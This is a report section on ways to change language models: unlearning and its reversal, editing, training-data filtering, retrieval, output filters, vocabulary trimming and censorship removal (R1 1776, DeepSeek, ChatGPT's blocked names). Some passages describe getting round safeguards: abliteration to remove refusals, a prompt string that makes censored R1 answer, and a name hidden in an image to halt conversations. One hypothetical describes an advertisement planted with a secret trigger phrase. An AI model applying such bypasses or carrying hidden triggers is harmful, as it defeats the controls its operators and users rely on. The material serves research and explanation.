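Nobody can calculate how much information about a set of facts remains in a large model's weights after unlearning, so Deeb and Roger estimated it. They collected facts that can't be inferred from one another, such as the years of unconnected events, and applied unlearning to all of them. A tester then trained the model on some of the facts to try to recover the others. Because the facts were independent, any that the model recovered must still have been in its weights.

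On facts from the original training, the unlearned models regained at least 88% of the accuracy of models that had never undergone unlearning. This held for RMU, gradient difference and training on wrong answers, at settings that kept the model useful. Much harsher settings also often failed to remove the facts, so the need to protect other knowledge does not explain the failure.

The result also casts doubt on an earlier argument for RMU. RMU's developers had trained simple classifiers to read the missing answers from the model's activations, and when the classifiers failed, they took this as a sign that RMU does more than hide knowledge. Deeb and Roger's models show that facts can remain in the weights even when such classifiers can't read them. The developers had also suspected that RMU "obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it", because it changes only three layers. They designed it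 mainly for hosted models, whose owners decide who may train them further.

Invented birthdays, which Deeb and Roger had added by fine-tuning shortly before, were easier to remove. Recovery stayed below 35% for two of the three methods, but not for RMU. MUSE's models also learned its articles and books through fine-tuning, so its task may be easier than a real request to remove something learned in pretraining.

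Unlearning can therefore keep a hosted model from saying something in most conversations. For an open-weight model, the evidence supports a weaker claim that unlearning makes the knowledge inconvenient to reach, and the people it is most important to stop are also the most likely to make the effort to recover it.

### Replacing compared with removing

Editing and unlearning have much the same mathematical form. In *KnowledgeSmith*, Luo, Zhou and colleagues (2025) write both as a search for weights that move some answers towards a target, leave other answers alone and stay close to the original model's. The target is a new fact in editing and a neutral answer in unlearning.

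Researchers compared editing with unlearning on 13 models with 1 billion to 123 billion weights, mainly using AlphaEdit for editing and ReLearn for unlearning. The facts came from biology, economics, history and physics, and formed hierarchies from broad concepts to single examples, so changing one fact ought to affect others.

When models answered open questions, editing altered related facts that should have stayed the same in 35% of cases, compared with 15% for unlearning. Unlearning more often left old knowledge in place, in 35% of cases compared with 20% for editing. Editing also produced more contradictions (30% against 12%). Unlearning took about 12 minutes for 1,000 examples, while editing took six hours.

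Luo and colleagues relate this to changes in the weight matrices. Editing mostly turned the directions a matrix uses and changed their strength a little, while unlearning sharply shrank some directions without reliably turning them towards anything else. That fits the findings on recovery, since a weakened direction may still be there for further training to strengthen.

In this comparison, Luo and colleagues set up the unlearning method to replace old facts with new ones, because they thought this was closer to real use, where people update knowledge instead of erasing it. A method built for removing facts might perform worse at replacing them, so the results are better evidence about which side effects to expect than about how completely either approach can erase a fact.

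### Leaving the material out

A developer can avoid the problem by removing the material before training. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens, some on complete data and others on data with certain biology filtered out. The strictest filter dropped every document containing two or more terms from a list, or 8.4% of the pretraining documents. A gentler version, used only in the last stage of training, sent such documents to a small classifier and kept those it classified as harmless. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training, and the filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated subjects.

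The filtered models regained little of the missing knowledge through 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of text on the subject. According to O'Brien and colleagues, people can undo protections added after training within several hundred steps. One such protection, which scrambles activations much as RMU does, wore off when the researchers fine-tuned the model on ordinary Wikipedia text, but filtering withstood the same fine-tuning. A hospital that adapted a model with the scrambling protection to its own documents might remove the safeguard by accident.

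Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, asked whether a developer could do better still by suppressing the subject during training. They used medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge and removed the most medical documents, a fifth of the training text. Then, after every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step of gradient ascent on some of the removed documents. Gradient ascent wrecks finished models but did little harm here, presumably because the ordinary steps in between repaired the damage.

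Researchers measured how much medical text each model had to be trained on before it could predict such text as well as an unfiltered model. Their largest model, with about 1 billion weights, needed 0.10 million tokens after filtering alone, 0.15 million after filtering and RMU, and 2.09 million after suppression during training. The advantage of suppression over filtering alone grew with model size, from 3 times in the smallest model to 20 times in the largest. Suppression also made the model worse at biology, a related subject.

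The 0.10 million tokens for filtering is far below the 300 million in *Deep Ignorance*, but the two experiments measured different things. Glarou and Jaggi tested how well their models predicted medical papers, which the models could get better at partly by learning how such papers are written. *Deep Ignorance* tested whether its models could answer specific questions. Only *Deep Ignorance* compared filtering with protections added to an unfiltered model after training, and it found that filtering lasted far longer. Glarou and Jaggi applied RMU only to a model trained on filtered data, and it made that model slightly more resistant.

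This route is open only to someone who controls the training data and can pay for the training. The evidence here favours Zacchiroli's argument in the Debian debate that some changes cannot start from the trained model. It also gives some support to the LWN reader who would filter misogyny out of the training set. However, these experiments concerned factual knowledge, and an attitude that runs through millions of documents may be harder to filter. Better unlearning methods could still weaken Zacchiroli's argument, as another reader expected, but those tested so far have not.

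Filtering does not stop a model from using information later supplied in its input. When O'Brien and colleagues included a passage containing the answer in the input, the filtered models answered about as well as the unfiltered one. This can benefit the owner of a hosted model, who can supply sensitive material to trusted customers and withhold it from everyone else. But anyone who has the relevant document can give it to a downloaded model.

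## Changes made around the model: retrieval, added memory and output filters

A newspaper can also correct the prime minister's name by adding text to a model's input, or it can run a program that blocks the old name before readers see it. Neither method changes the weights, so it is debatable whether the newspaper has modified the model.

### Correcting a fact in the prompt

The simplest correction is to add a sentence at the start of the input, such as "Andy Burnham is the prime minister of the United Kingdom". Zheng, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Can We Edit Factual Knowledge by In-Context Learning?*, tried this with GPT-J. The model rated the new answer as more likely than the old one for 99.7% of the edited prompts and 91.0% of reworded ones. But the added sentence also changed its answers to prompts about similar subjects, where the old answer was still right. The model preferred the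 old answer on only 37.9% of these prompts, compared with 83.2% without the added sentence.

In-context knowledge editing (IKE) puts 32 worked examples before the user's question. Each example states a new fact, asks a question and gives the answer. Some ask about the fact in the same words, some reword it, and others ask about a different subject and give the unchanged answer. This last kind is meant to teach the model when not to apply the new fact. Software picks examples that resemble the correction and puts the most similar ones last, next to the user's question.

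With the examples, GPT-J kept the right answer for 77.0% of the similar subjects, nearly as many as after a ROME edit (78.5%). OPT, a model with 175 billion weights, kept it for 85.1% when given the examples. These tests only compared the probabilities of two answers, so they don't show what either model would have written for a user.

Zheng and colleagues were partly looking for a way to correct hosted models. More recent work mostly tries to choose better examples, and *Dynamic Retriever for In-Context Knowledge Editing via Policy Optimization* (2025) trains the software that selects them. A prompt with examples for thousands of corrections would be slow and expensive to process, so a larger collection of facts needs a way to find the few relevant to each question.

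### Looking facts up

Retrieval does this with a search. The software turns each stored text into a vector, giving similar vectors to texts with similar meanings. It then turns each incoming question into a vector, finds the stored texts whose vectors are nearest, and adds those texts to the model's input. To update a fact, the newspaper replaces a document.

The largest comparison of retrieval with editing is *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs*, by Thede, Roth and colleagues (2025). They extracted the facts that had changed or appeared between copies of Wikidata saved from February to July 2024, and used a language model to turn these into 506,035 questions with answers. StableEdit's developers later used this dataset, called WikiBigEdit. Thede's team updated five models, each with about 7 or 8 billion weights, in eight batches. The retrieval system stored the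 questions and answers and looked up the two entries closest to each new question.

ROME and MEMIT collapsed within the first few hundred updates. Ordinary LoRA fine-tuning worked well for about 100,000 updates and then declined, but it kept working through the whole collection when the researchers blended each batch's corrections with the earlier ones. Retrieval beat every other method and at most doubled the time to produce an answer. Retrieval was almost perfect on the original questions, and scored 78.64% on reworded ones and 66.16% on versions written in the voice of a character such as a pirate or a detective.

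The near-perfect score means little, since the system had stored those exact questions with their answers. A newspaper would store articles instead, so the scores on reworded questions are a better guide. Those scores also fell for older facts with each new batch, because the search increasingly returned unrelated entries. A document store can therefore fail to return old corrections too, even though it still contains them.

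Retrieval hardly helped with multi-step questions. For example, WikiBigEdit includes the facts that the podcast was named after the iPod and that Apple makes the iPod. The combined question asks who makes the product the podcast was named after. Because it doesn't mention the iPod, a single search has little chance of finding the fact about Apple. The system found both facts for only 10% of multi-step questions, and even then the models struggled to combine them. A system that searched for the product first could then use its name to search for the maker, and newer models would probably be better at combining the two facts.

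Editing has improved since this comparison, which did not include AlphaEdit or the newer editors. After 500,000 edits from the same collection, StableEdit scored 66.9% on reworded questions. This is not far below retrieval's 78.64%, though the two studies used different models and may have scored answers differently. Later tests by Ren and colleagues also favoured retrieval but did not include StableEdit.

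*A Comprehensive Study of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2024) describes other weaknesses of retrieval. Searches often return passages irrelevant to the question, and a model may reason from the wrong one. Retrieval also works on whole passages, so it gives little control over which piece of information changes. When the search finds nothing useful, the model falls back on its weights, which still encode Keir Starmer as prime minister.

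### Editors with their own memory

Some editing methods combine a store of corrections with a more careful test of when to use them. A year after MEND, Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale*, introduced SERAC, which adds three things to an unchanged model: a list of edits, a classifier, and a second, smaller language model. For a question $x$, the classifier $g$ estimates the probability that each stored edit is relevant. If $z^*$ is the edit with the highest probability, the answer is

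$$\tilde f(x) = \begin{cases} h(z^*, x) & \text{if } g(z^*, x) \ge 0.5 \\ f(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $f$ is the original model and $h$ is the small one, which reads the edit together with the question. After an edit naming Boris Johnson as prime minister, a question such as "Where is Boris Johnson the PM?" should go to the small model, and a question about a mountain should go to the original.

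In a test with ten edits at once and many questions of this indirect kind, SERAC answered 91.3% correctly, compared with 51.5% for the next best method. SERAC changed the answers to only 2.8% of the questions that the edits should not have affected. Most errors came from the classifier, which recognised 85.5% of the difficult relevant questions, whereas the small model answered 98.7% of them correctly when it had the right edit.

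When Mitchell and colleagues instead gave the selected edit to the original model, as retrieval does, success fell to 27.8%. That model had only 770 million weights, so the result is weak evidence about current chat models, which routinely work from documents in their input.

SERAC needs no access to the original model's internals, so the same classifier and small model worked with several sizes of the original without further training. The drawback is that the small model has to answer every prompt the classifier sends it. It can supply a name, but it would also have to write the essay if a reader asked for one on Burnham's first months in office.

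GRACE keeps its corrections inside the model. In *Aging with GRACE* (2022), Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues attach a codebook to one layer. Each entry pairs a key, the activation that reached the layer when the model made a mistake, with a value that leads to the right answer. Each key also has a radius. If a new activation falls within the nearest key's radius, GRACE replaces the layer's output with the stored value. Otherwise the layer works as usual.

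The radii change as edits accumulate. Suppose a key has a radius of 1 and an editor wants to correct another mistake whose activation lies 1.5 away. A new entry would also start with a radius of 1, so the two would overlap. If both corrections have the same answer, GRACE widens the first radius to 2 and adds no new entry. If the answers differ, it creates the entry and gives both keys a radius of 0.75, half the distance between them. In one experiment, GRACE made 1,000 edits with only 137 keys.

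WISE edits a copy of some of the weights. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *WISE*, duplicate the second matrix $W$ of one feed-forward step and train only the duplicate, $W'$, on the corrections. The model then has to choose between them for each question. If $a$ is the vector that reaches the matrix, WISE uses the duplicate when

$$\left\| a\,(W' - W) \right\| > \epsilon$$

This works because training makes the two matrices give very different outputs for questions about edited facts and similar outputs for everything else. The threshold $\epsilon$ is the smallest difference that any edit produced.

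The table gives results from Wang and colleagues for Llama 2 7B after 1,000 edits from ZsRE.

| Method | Reliability | Generalisation | Locality |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ROME | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| GRACE | 93% | 8% | 100% |
| WISE | 77% | 72% | 100% |

GRACE nearly always corrected the original question but almost never a reworded one, presumably because rewording moves the activation outside the radius. That also helps explain its 1.2% score in the realistic tests by Yang and colleagues, who put instructions in front of each question. Thede and colleagues found that the advantage that makes WISE look like a good compromise wore off over a longer run, and by 10,000 updates its accuracy had fallen back to that of the unedited model.

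### Filters on the output

A filter can keep wrong or harmful information from reaching the user, but it cannot supply a missing fact. Unlike unlearning, filtering is not meant to remove anything from the model. Marda distinguishes handwritten rules from safeguard models, which are separate models that check whether a text breaks a policy.

The simplest handwritten rule is a list of forbidden words. It takes little compute and its results are predictable, but it treats an insult and a dictionary entry explaining that insult the same way, and it may miss misspellings. A safeguard model takes the rest of the text into account. It typically scores each answer on how likely the answer is to break the rules, and the software blocks answers that score above a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold blocks more bad answers but also more good ones.

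Software can also act while the model is still writing. It can check the text every few words and stop when something looks wrong, although it then has to judge unfinished sentences. Or it can change the scores from which the model picks its next token. If the scores are $s_1, s_2, \dots$, the probability of token $i$ is usually

$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

Setting $s_i$ to minus infinity makes the token's probability zero, so the model has to produce a different one. If a model wrote "Starmer" as "Star" and "mer", banning "Star" to block the name would also stop it from writing "Star Wars", so the software has to track sequences of tokens instead.

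Even an accurate safeguard model can be wrong about most of what it blocks, because bad answers are rare. Suppose a service produces a million answers a day, of which 1 in 1,000 breaks its rules. If the safeguard model catches 95% of the bad answers and wrongly blocks 1% of the good ones, it will block 950 bad answers and 9,990 good ones each day.

| | Answers | Blocked | Let through |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
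| Break the rules | 1,000 | 950 | 50 |
| Harmless | 999,000 | 9,990 | 989,010 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,940 | 989,060 |

Only 950 of the 10,940 blocked answers, or 8.7%, were bad. Catching every bad answer would raise this share only to 9.1%. Wrongly blocking 0.1% of harmless answers instead of 1% would raise it to 48.7%, but the filter would still block more harmless answers than bad ones. For 90% of blocked answers to be bad, the filter could wrongly block only about 1 in 9,500 harmless answers.

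How many wrongly blocked answers are acceptable depends on the harm the filter is meant to prevent. A service might tolerate ten for every correctly blocked answer if the filter is there to prevent help with biological weapons, but probably not if it is there to catch rude words. A user whose question goes unanswered usually cannot tell whether the block was a mistake.

### The names that stopped ChatGPT

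In late November 2024, ChatGPT users noticed that the chatbot would not write the name "David Mayer". It stopped with an error message and ended the conversation. 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* found that the names of two American law professors, Jonathan Zittrain and Jonathan Turley, had the same effect. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) listed three more: Brian Hood, David Faber and Guido Scorza.

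Ars Technica attributed the errors that certain names caused in ChatGPT to a fixed filter on the model's output. The same names caused no errors in OpenAI's programming interface or on its test site for developers, so the block was in the ChatGPT application, not the model's weights.

ChatGPT's name filter probably began with Hood, an Australian mayor. ChatGPT had falsely said he went to prison for bribery, when he had exposed it. He threatened to sue, and in April 2023 OpenAI agreed to filter out the false statements. ChatGPT had also invented a sexual harassment scandal about Turley. But Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT's Banned Names* objected that Ars Technica was speculating, like everyone else, about why the names were blocked. Zittrain said he had never asked for his name to be blocked, according to The New York Times' *Why Wouldn't ChatGPT Say This Dead Professor's Name?* (2024).

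OpenAI said that one of its tools had flagged "David Mayer" by mistake, and it soon lifted the block. It did not say which David Mayer, if any, the tool had meant to protect. One man of that name, a theatre professor in Manchester who died in 2023, had spent years with frozen payments and thwarted travel plans because a Chechen rebel on a terrorism watch list had used the name as an alias. A block on a name affects everyone who shares it. Ars Technica pointed out that a teacher with a pupil called David Mayer could not have used ChatGPT to sort a class list.

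The filter also let strangers interrupt other people's conversations. Riley Goodside, an engineer at Scale AI, hid the name in faint letters in a picture of an equation, and ChatGPT stopped when it processed the picture. A website owner might have been able to keep ChatGPT from reading a page by hiding the name there.

The filter stopped ChatGPT from repeating the false story about Hood, which was the urgent problem in 2023, but it also stopped ChatGPT from telling the true one. The programming interface had no such filter, so any product built on it could still have repeated whatever the model generated about him. Correcting the fact in the weights would have applied to those products too, if the edit had worked.

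Users had to find the list of blocked names by trial and error. Asking the chatbot did not help, because the model had no information about the filter. When The New York Times asked why it had been unable to write Mayer's name, the chatbot answered that it could normally mention any name. Marda argues that filters can be open too, so that outsiders can inspect the rules. OpenAI could have published its list without releasing any weights, but doing so would have publicly identified people who had complained about privacy.

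### DeepSeek inside and outside its app

DeepSeek offers both a hosted service and downloadable weights, so one can separate a filter from the model behind it. In January 2025, when its app was the most downloaded in Apple's App Store, Fortune (2025) reported that the app and website avoided subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre. Some people assumed that the restrictions were part of the app and that running the model on their own computer would avoid them.

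Running DeepSeek locally removes only some of its censorship. Kowatek's *No, DeepSeek isn’t uncensored if you run it locally*, a repost of a TechCrunch article, cites a Wired investigation that found censorship in both the application and the model's training. When Wired ran a copy locally, the model's written reasoning included a reminder to "avoid mentioning" events like the Cultural Revolution. TechCrunch also found clear censorship in a copy available through Groq, another company's service. These were brief checks of early models, and later ones may behave differently.

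Downloading the weights therefore removed one of the two layers. Changing the other would require fine-tuning or editing the model, which the published weights allow. Users of the app could not change either layer or tell which one had caused a refusal. Jasser faced the same uncertainty with Kimi's history app.

### Whether the model has changed

Researchers often count changes around a model as editing. Zhang and colleagues treat the use of external knowledge as one of three kinds of knowledge editing. *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines editing as a function that turns a model into a "post-edited model", then applies this definition to a model with frozen weights. The post-edited model is then the original model together with its new prompt.

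That makes sense for comparing methods, because someone who asks for the prime minister's name cares only about the answer. It is less useful for deciding what is open, because the methods differ in the access they need, and several need only the access any paying customer has.

| Method | What changes | Access needed | Can a customer use it on a hosted model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-context editing, retrieval | The input | Input and output | Yes |
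| SERAC | Which model answers | Input and output | Yes |
| Filter on finished text | The output | Output | Yes |
| Blocking tokens | The choice of the next token | Token scores | Only if the owner provides a control for it |
| GRACE | One layer's activations | The model's internals | No |
| WISE | A copy of one matrix | The weights | No |

If adding documents or a filter counted as modifying a model, every hosted model with a programming interface would be modifiable, and modifiability would no longer distinguish open models from closed ones. Similarly, a browser extension that hides advertisements changes what its user sees on a website but doesn't make the website open source. GRACE and WISE are closer to modification because they need access to the model's internals. Someone could also publish a GRACE codebook or a WISE matrix for others to add to their own copies, much as people share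 LoRA corrections.

Open weights matter more for removing components around a model than for adding them. A business that builds on a hosted model can add its own output filter but cannot remove the owner's. Anyone running an open-weight model can disable any filter that came with it, which is one reason Casper and colleagues do not count output filters among the safeguards specific to such models. This helps a historian whose questions trigger a badly designed filter, as well as people the filter was right to stop.

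Retrieval does give customers of hosted models some independence. If the owner retires a model, customers still have their documents and can connect them to another one, whereas they lose a hosted fine-tuned model when its base model is retired. But the hosted model has to receive the documents to use them, which may rule out this approach for a hospital's patient records.

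## Which changes need the training data

In the Debian debate, Zacchiroli argued that some changes cannot start from a trained model, but he did not list any. One way to test this claim is to identify the minimum a person needs to make each common change.

The table uses four levels of access. "Outputs only" means ordinary use of a model, with control over what goes in and what reaches the reader. "Substitute text" means text from elsewhere, such as a sample of Wikipedia, used where the training data might have been used instead.

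| Change | Least access needed | What other access allows |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting a fact for one's own readers | Outputs only | With the weights, the correction can go into the model and travel with each copy |
| Correcting a fact in the model | Weights | Substitute text helps some algorithms protect other facts |
| Adding a subject area to the model | Weights with substitute text | Retrieval can supply documents with outputs only |
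| Weakening a topic in the model | Weights with substitute text | A filter can hide the topic with outputs only; the original data make it possible to retrain without it |
| Removing one document's influence | Original data | Weights and a copy of the document are enough to make the model less likely to repeat it |
| Shrinking the vocabulary | Weights | Substitute text allows much deeper cuts |
| Finding out why a model behaves as it does | Original data | Weights can reveal which parts of the model are involved |

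Someone with only the weights and some suitable text can make most of these changes. The other two need the original training data, one to undo part of the model's training and the other to explain it.

### Text that stands in for the training data

ROME and MEMIT use a matrix $C$ to protect existing facts. Meng and colleagues estimated it by running 100,000 samples of Wikipedia text through GPT-J, and Tian and colleagues still used 100,000 samples in 2026. Neither team needed the developers' own corpus, although Wikipedia is often part of training data and so is a fairly close substitute.

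In *Efficient Knowledge Editing via Minimal Precomputation*, Gupta, Lu and colleagues (2025) worked out how little text an editor needs. MEMIT has to invert the sum of one rank-one matrix per key. A key in GPT-J has 16,384 numbers, so the sum has no inverse unless it includes at least 16,384 independent keys. Edits were worse with that minimum, but twice as many, or about 33,000 tokens, worked nearly as well as the usual 44 million, which had taken 36 hours to process on one graphics processor. Llama 2 sometimes needed ten times the minimum, still only about 0.25% of the usual amount. Gupta and colleagues did not test long sequences of edits or measure damage to the models' general abilities, where a poor estimate of $C$ might matter more.

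An editor may not need sample text. When Liu and colleagues replaced $C$ with the identity matrix, locality on Qwen2.5-7B was 63.3%, against 63.8% for a similar method that used $C$. On Llama 3.1 8B the scores were 64.8% and 65.2%. The two methods also differed in how they searched for new values, and the test covered only several facts about one subject. But the unedited models scored 64.3% and 65.3%, so perfect statistics from the original corpus could have raised locality by about a point at most.

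Unlearning depends more on the choice of text, especially for the retain set. Retain sets can be small. *CURaTE* (2026), which proposes a method that needs no retain set, lists sets of 150 to 3,800 examples for four standard tests. But it is hard to make a small set representative. The Wikipedia articles used in RMU, for example, did not preserve the model's knowledge of ordinary virology.

*Reliable Unlearning Harmful Information in LLMs with Metamorphosis Representation Projection* (2025) describes an experiment in which the retain set covered only one subject, either language or social science. Accuracy on social science questions fell by less than 5 percentage points with the paper's own method and by about 15 with most others. After unlearning with the paper's method, the model also answered fewer of the unwanted questions correctly, about 40% compared with about 50% for most other methods.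 A related subject can therefore substitute for the missing one, but how well depends heavily on the algorithm. The experiment compared one small dataset with another, so it does not show what a developer's full pretraining corpus would have added.

*A Certified Unlearning Approach without Access to Source Data* (2025) derives a limit on how much a model unlearned with substitute data can differ from one retrained without the unwanted documents. The proof relies on assumptions about the loss that large language models are unlikely to satisfy. Someone who has never seen the original data can also only estimate how closely the substitute matches it.

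### Shrinking a vocabulary

The opening post of *What does "preferred form" really mean in Open Source?* gives an example of a change that supposedly requires the training data: "without the data, you cannot reduce the vocabulary of a LLM." A model's vocabulary is the list of tokens it can read and write, and its weights include at least one table with a row of numbers for each token. A company that serves customers only in Thai and English may be storing rows for dozens of other writing systems.

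The claim was already wrong when it appeared. *An Efficient Multilingual Language Model Compression through Vocabulary Trimming* (2023) had described how to collect text in the language to be kept, find which tokens occur in it and delete the embedding rows for all the others. A model that is already fine-tuned needs no further training after this.

Singkul (2026), in *The Vocabulary Tax*, found a flaw in the usual procedure. Many tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens, build long tokens by joining shorter ones. Suppose a tokenizer makes "prime" from "pr" and "ime". If "ime" is always joined to something, it may never appear alone in the sample, and the usual procedure then deletes it. The row for "prime" remains, but the tokenizer can no longer produce that token. Singkul fixes this by also keeping the parts of every kept token, which adds a median of 5.9% more rows.

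A user also has to know whether the sample was large enough. Singkul estimates the share of new text that the trimmed tokenizer will split differently as

$$\hat r = \frac{N_1}{N}$$

where $N$ is the number of tokens in the sample and $N_1$ is the number of removable tokens that occur in it exactly once. If a sample of 200,000 tokens contains 1,000 of these, about 0.5% of new text should come out differently. The reasoning is that a sample with many one-off tokens has probably missed many others.

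Singkul tested six models, with 270 million to 3 billion weights, in 11 languages. Where the estimate was below 1%, trimming removed a median of 89.7% of the rows, and the models became at most 2% worse at predicting text. English was the hardest language to trim for, because much of a typical vocabulary is English. With 4,000 lines of sample text, one model became 23.3% worse at predicting English. A safe trim would need about 190,000 lines.

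The sample also has to resemble what users will write. When Singkul trimmed with one kind of text and tested on another, the share of text split differently was typically 1.7 times as high as when the two matched. The developer's training data might therefore be a worse guide than a company's own customer messages.

Larger cuts to the vocabulary may require some retraining, but not on the original training data. *Cross-Tokenizer Likelihood Scoring Algorithms for Language Model Distillation* (2025) reduced the vocabulary of a small Qwen model from 151,643 entries to as few as 16,000, then trained it to imitate a model with the full vocabulary. The smallest version used 13.5% less memory, and the trimmed models still performed well. Adding tokens requires training because the new embedding rows contain nothing useful beforehand, but the text for this could also come from outside the original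 data.

The forum post argues more convincingly that if developers start releasing models that break when anyone fine-tunes them, people with the training data could still train a modified version. Youssef and colleagues proposed a locked model of this kind.

### An advertisement in the weights

Zhou said that if a model began to deliver advertisements, anyone other than its maker would need the training data to diagnose the fault and remove them. If a downloaded model kept recommending Roomlark, a hotel-booking site invented for this example, when people asked about travel, its users could try four repairs.

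A filter could delete every sentence that contains "Roomlark", and it would work immediately. But it would miss "the booking site with the orange bird", and it would delete a useful answer about getting a refund from Roomlark. Searching the filtered answers for the name would not reveal either problem, so someone would have to read a sample of answers before and after filtering.

Editing a single fact would not help much, because ROME ties each change to a subject, and the advertisement might appear with Paris, Rome and cheap flights. A better choice would be abliteration, an edit that people mostly use to stop models refusing requests. The editor finds a direction $\hat r$ for advertising, as in steering, and scales it to length one. The editor then changes each matrix $W$ that adds to the model's running vectors:

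$$W' = (I - \hat r \hat r^{\top})\,W$$

After this, none of those matrices can add anything in the direction $\hat r$.

Ko (2026), in *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased*, shows that such an edit can leave bias in place. Ko, a member of Taiwan's parliament, compared two open-weight models with abliterated copies that others had published. In a Qwen model, the edit removed every refusal to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown and moved the answers somewhat away from Beijing's position. But the model still affirmed that Taiwan is part of the People's Republic of China, whether Ko asked in English or in either Chinese script. A similar edit might stop the model from advertising Roomlark but leave it rating Roomlark's hotels too highly. A tester could check by giving the model the same hotel descriptions under Roomlark's name and a competitor's and comparing the ratings.

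Fine-tuning could remove the advertisements from a wider range of answers. Someone would write several thousand travel questions with honest answers and train the model on them. The advertisements might still appear in languages the examples left out, or after a secret phrase known to whoever planted them. A tester should try questions outside the training examples, in several languages, but they would have little chance of guessing the phrase.

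With the training data, someone could search for Roomlark, remove the suspicious documents and retrain. If those documents were the cause, the new model would not learn the advertisements or the secret phrase. If the developer had added the advertisements in post-training, repeating only that stage, which is much shorter, might be enough. Retraining would fail if the developer had left the planted documents out of the published data. It would also change other answers, so the new model would need the same tests as a fine-tuned one, although the search would give people a better idea of what to test.

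Zhou's claim is therefore too strong about repair, since outsiders have a good chance of removing an advertisement they can see. The claim is better supported for diagnosis, because outsiders could not easily tell from the weights alone whether Roomlark had paid the developer or had many enthusiastic customers on travel forums.

### R1 1776

Perplexity, an American AI search company, tried this kind of repair on the political censorship in DeepSeek-R1, whose weights are public but whose training data are not. In February 2025 it released an altered version, R1 1776, with downloadable weights.

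Experts identified about 300 censored topics, and Perplexity trained a classifier to recognise them in several languages. It used the classifier to select 40,000 user prompts, prepared factual answers with written-out reasoning, and fine-tuned R1 on the prompts and answers, according to *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored*. Perplexity said good answers were hard to find. The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1* reports that the company did not disclose exactly where it got them. The fine-tuning therefore added undisclosed training data of its own.

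Perplexity tested the model on more than 1,000 examples, with human annotators and language models as judges. Perplexity's model card, *R1 1776*, describes the result as "unbiased, accurate, and factual" and says mathematics and reasoning were as good as before.

Outsiders got mixed results. In March 2025 China Media Project (2025), which studies Chinese media, found that Perplexity's free version gave more nuanced answers in English on most contentious topics, but that its Chinese answers had hardly changed. Its answer to a question in Chinese about Taiwan still included the claim that the island had been "an inalienable part of China since ancient times".

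Compression may explain some of the Chinese answers. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) tested a smaller R1 1776 with 70 billion weights, at its normal precision of 16 bits per weight and in a compressed 8-bit copy. The 8-bit copy refused ten groups of politically sensitive topics, and the 16-bit version refused none of them. A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the company's service had been running a compressed version, while its developers had evaluated the uncompressed one. Perplexity had fixed this by 8 April, but nobody appears to have repeated the questions that led to the Chinese answers since the fix.

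Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *R1dacted*, tested R1 1776 on 10,030 English prompts that the original R1 had censored, and it censored none. For 600 of these prompts, they also got the original R1 to answer by adding a string to the prompt, then compared the two models' answers. One judge model rated the original's answer more factual in 62.5% of cases, and another did so in 58.2%. In one answer, R1 1776 wrongly described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader in the 1989 protests. The judges had to pick a winner each time and may have made mistakes, but the results suggest that the fine-tuning that removed R1's refusals also made its answers somewhat less accurate.

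R1 1776 is good evidence that a third party can substantially change a model's behaviour without its training data. According to *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026), other groups have edited or compressed R1 to remove the weights most associated with censorship. Not everyone with the weights could afford Perplexity's approach, however. Naseh and colleagues consider post-training a model of this size beyond an academic budget, whereas the string they added cost almost nothing.

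### Explaining a change and checking it

Ko's other model was Nemotron 3.5 Bolt, from the American company NVIDIA. The unedited model was asked whether Taiwan is part of the People's Republic. It gave "yes" a probability of 0.91 when the question was written in Simplified Chinese characters, which are standard in mainland China, and 0.06 when the same sentence was written in the Traditional characters used in Taiwan.

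Ko looked for an explanation in 740,000 public web documents and found that Simplified Chinese text about Taiwan used Beijing's terms 3.7 times as often as Traditional text did. This difference is a plausible cause, but the documents were not NVIDIA's training set. NVIDIA also lists post-training data generated with Chinese models, but doesn't give enough detail to show whether those data contributed.

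The answers were much easier to change than to explain. A four-sentence instruction at the start of the input raised the abliterated Qwen model's score to between 0.93 and 0.97, on a scale from −1 (Beijing's position) to +1 (Taiwan's).

Rager and colleagues found the same limit with refusals. They could list the topics a model avoided, but said they would need the training data to tell whether a developer had taught the model to avoid those topics or it had generalised by accident. When a dataset is open, researchers can at least search it. A study in *Nature* used the public dataset CulturaX to examine how Chinese propaganda gets into training data (Fortune, 2026). But finding a document in the data does not prove that it caused an answer. The most direct test would be to train models with and without that document.

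Some checks require only the weights. Ko compared the original and abliterated files and confirmed that the edits had changed only the matrices their makers had named, 100 in Bolt and 144 in Qwen. The comparison does not show how those changes affect the model's answers.

People have to test a model's behaviour to find out what it has learned to refuse, and the training data can help them judge their tests. Rager and colleagues tried their search for forbidden topics on Tulu 3, a model whose safety training data are public. They found about 83% of the 36 kinds of request it had learned to refuse. They could calculate that figure only because the list was published, and for most other models there is nothing to compare the results with.

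Unlearning has the same problem. *Reinforcement Unlearning via Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) states that without the true training corpus, researchers can verify unlearning only by testing the model on examples. *The Erasure Illusion* (2025) shows that such tests can mislead because a model can pass them on the forget set while keeping closely related knowledge. A hospital with the full corpus could search it for other documents about the same patient and use them to write more test questions.

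Inspecting the training data would not have revealed every problem with R1 1776. Refusals returned in the 8-bit copy when someone compressed the finished weights, so the only way to find them was to test the copy people were using.

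## What European law counts as open and as a modification

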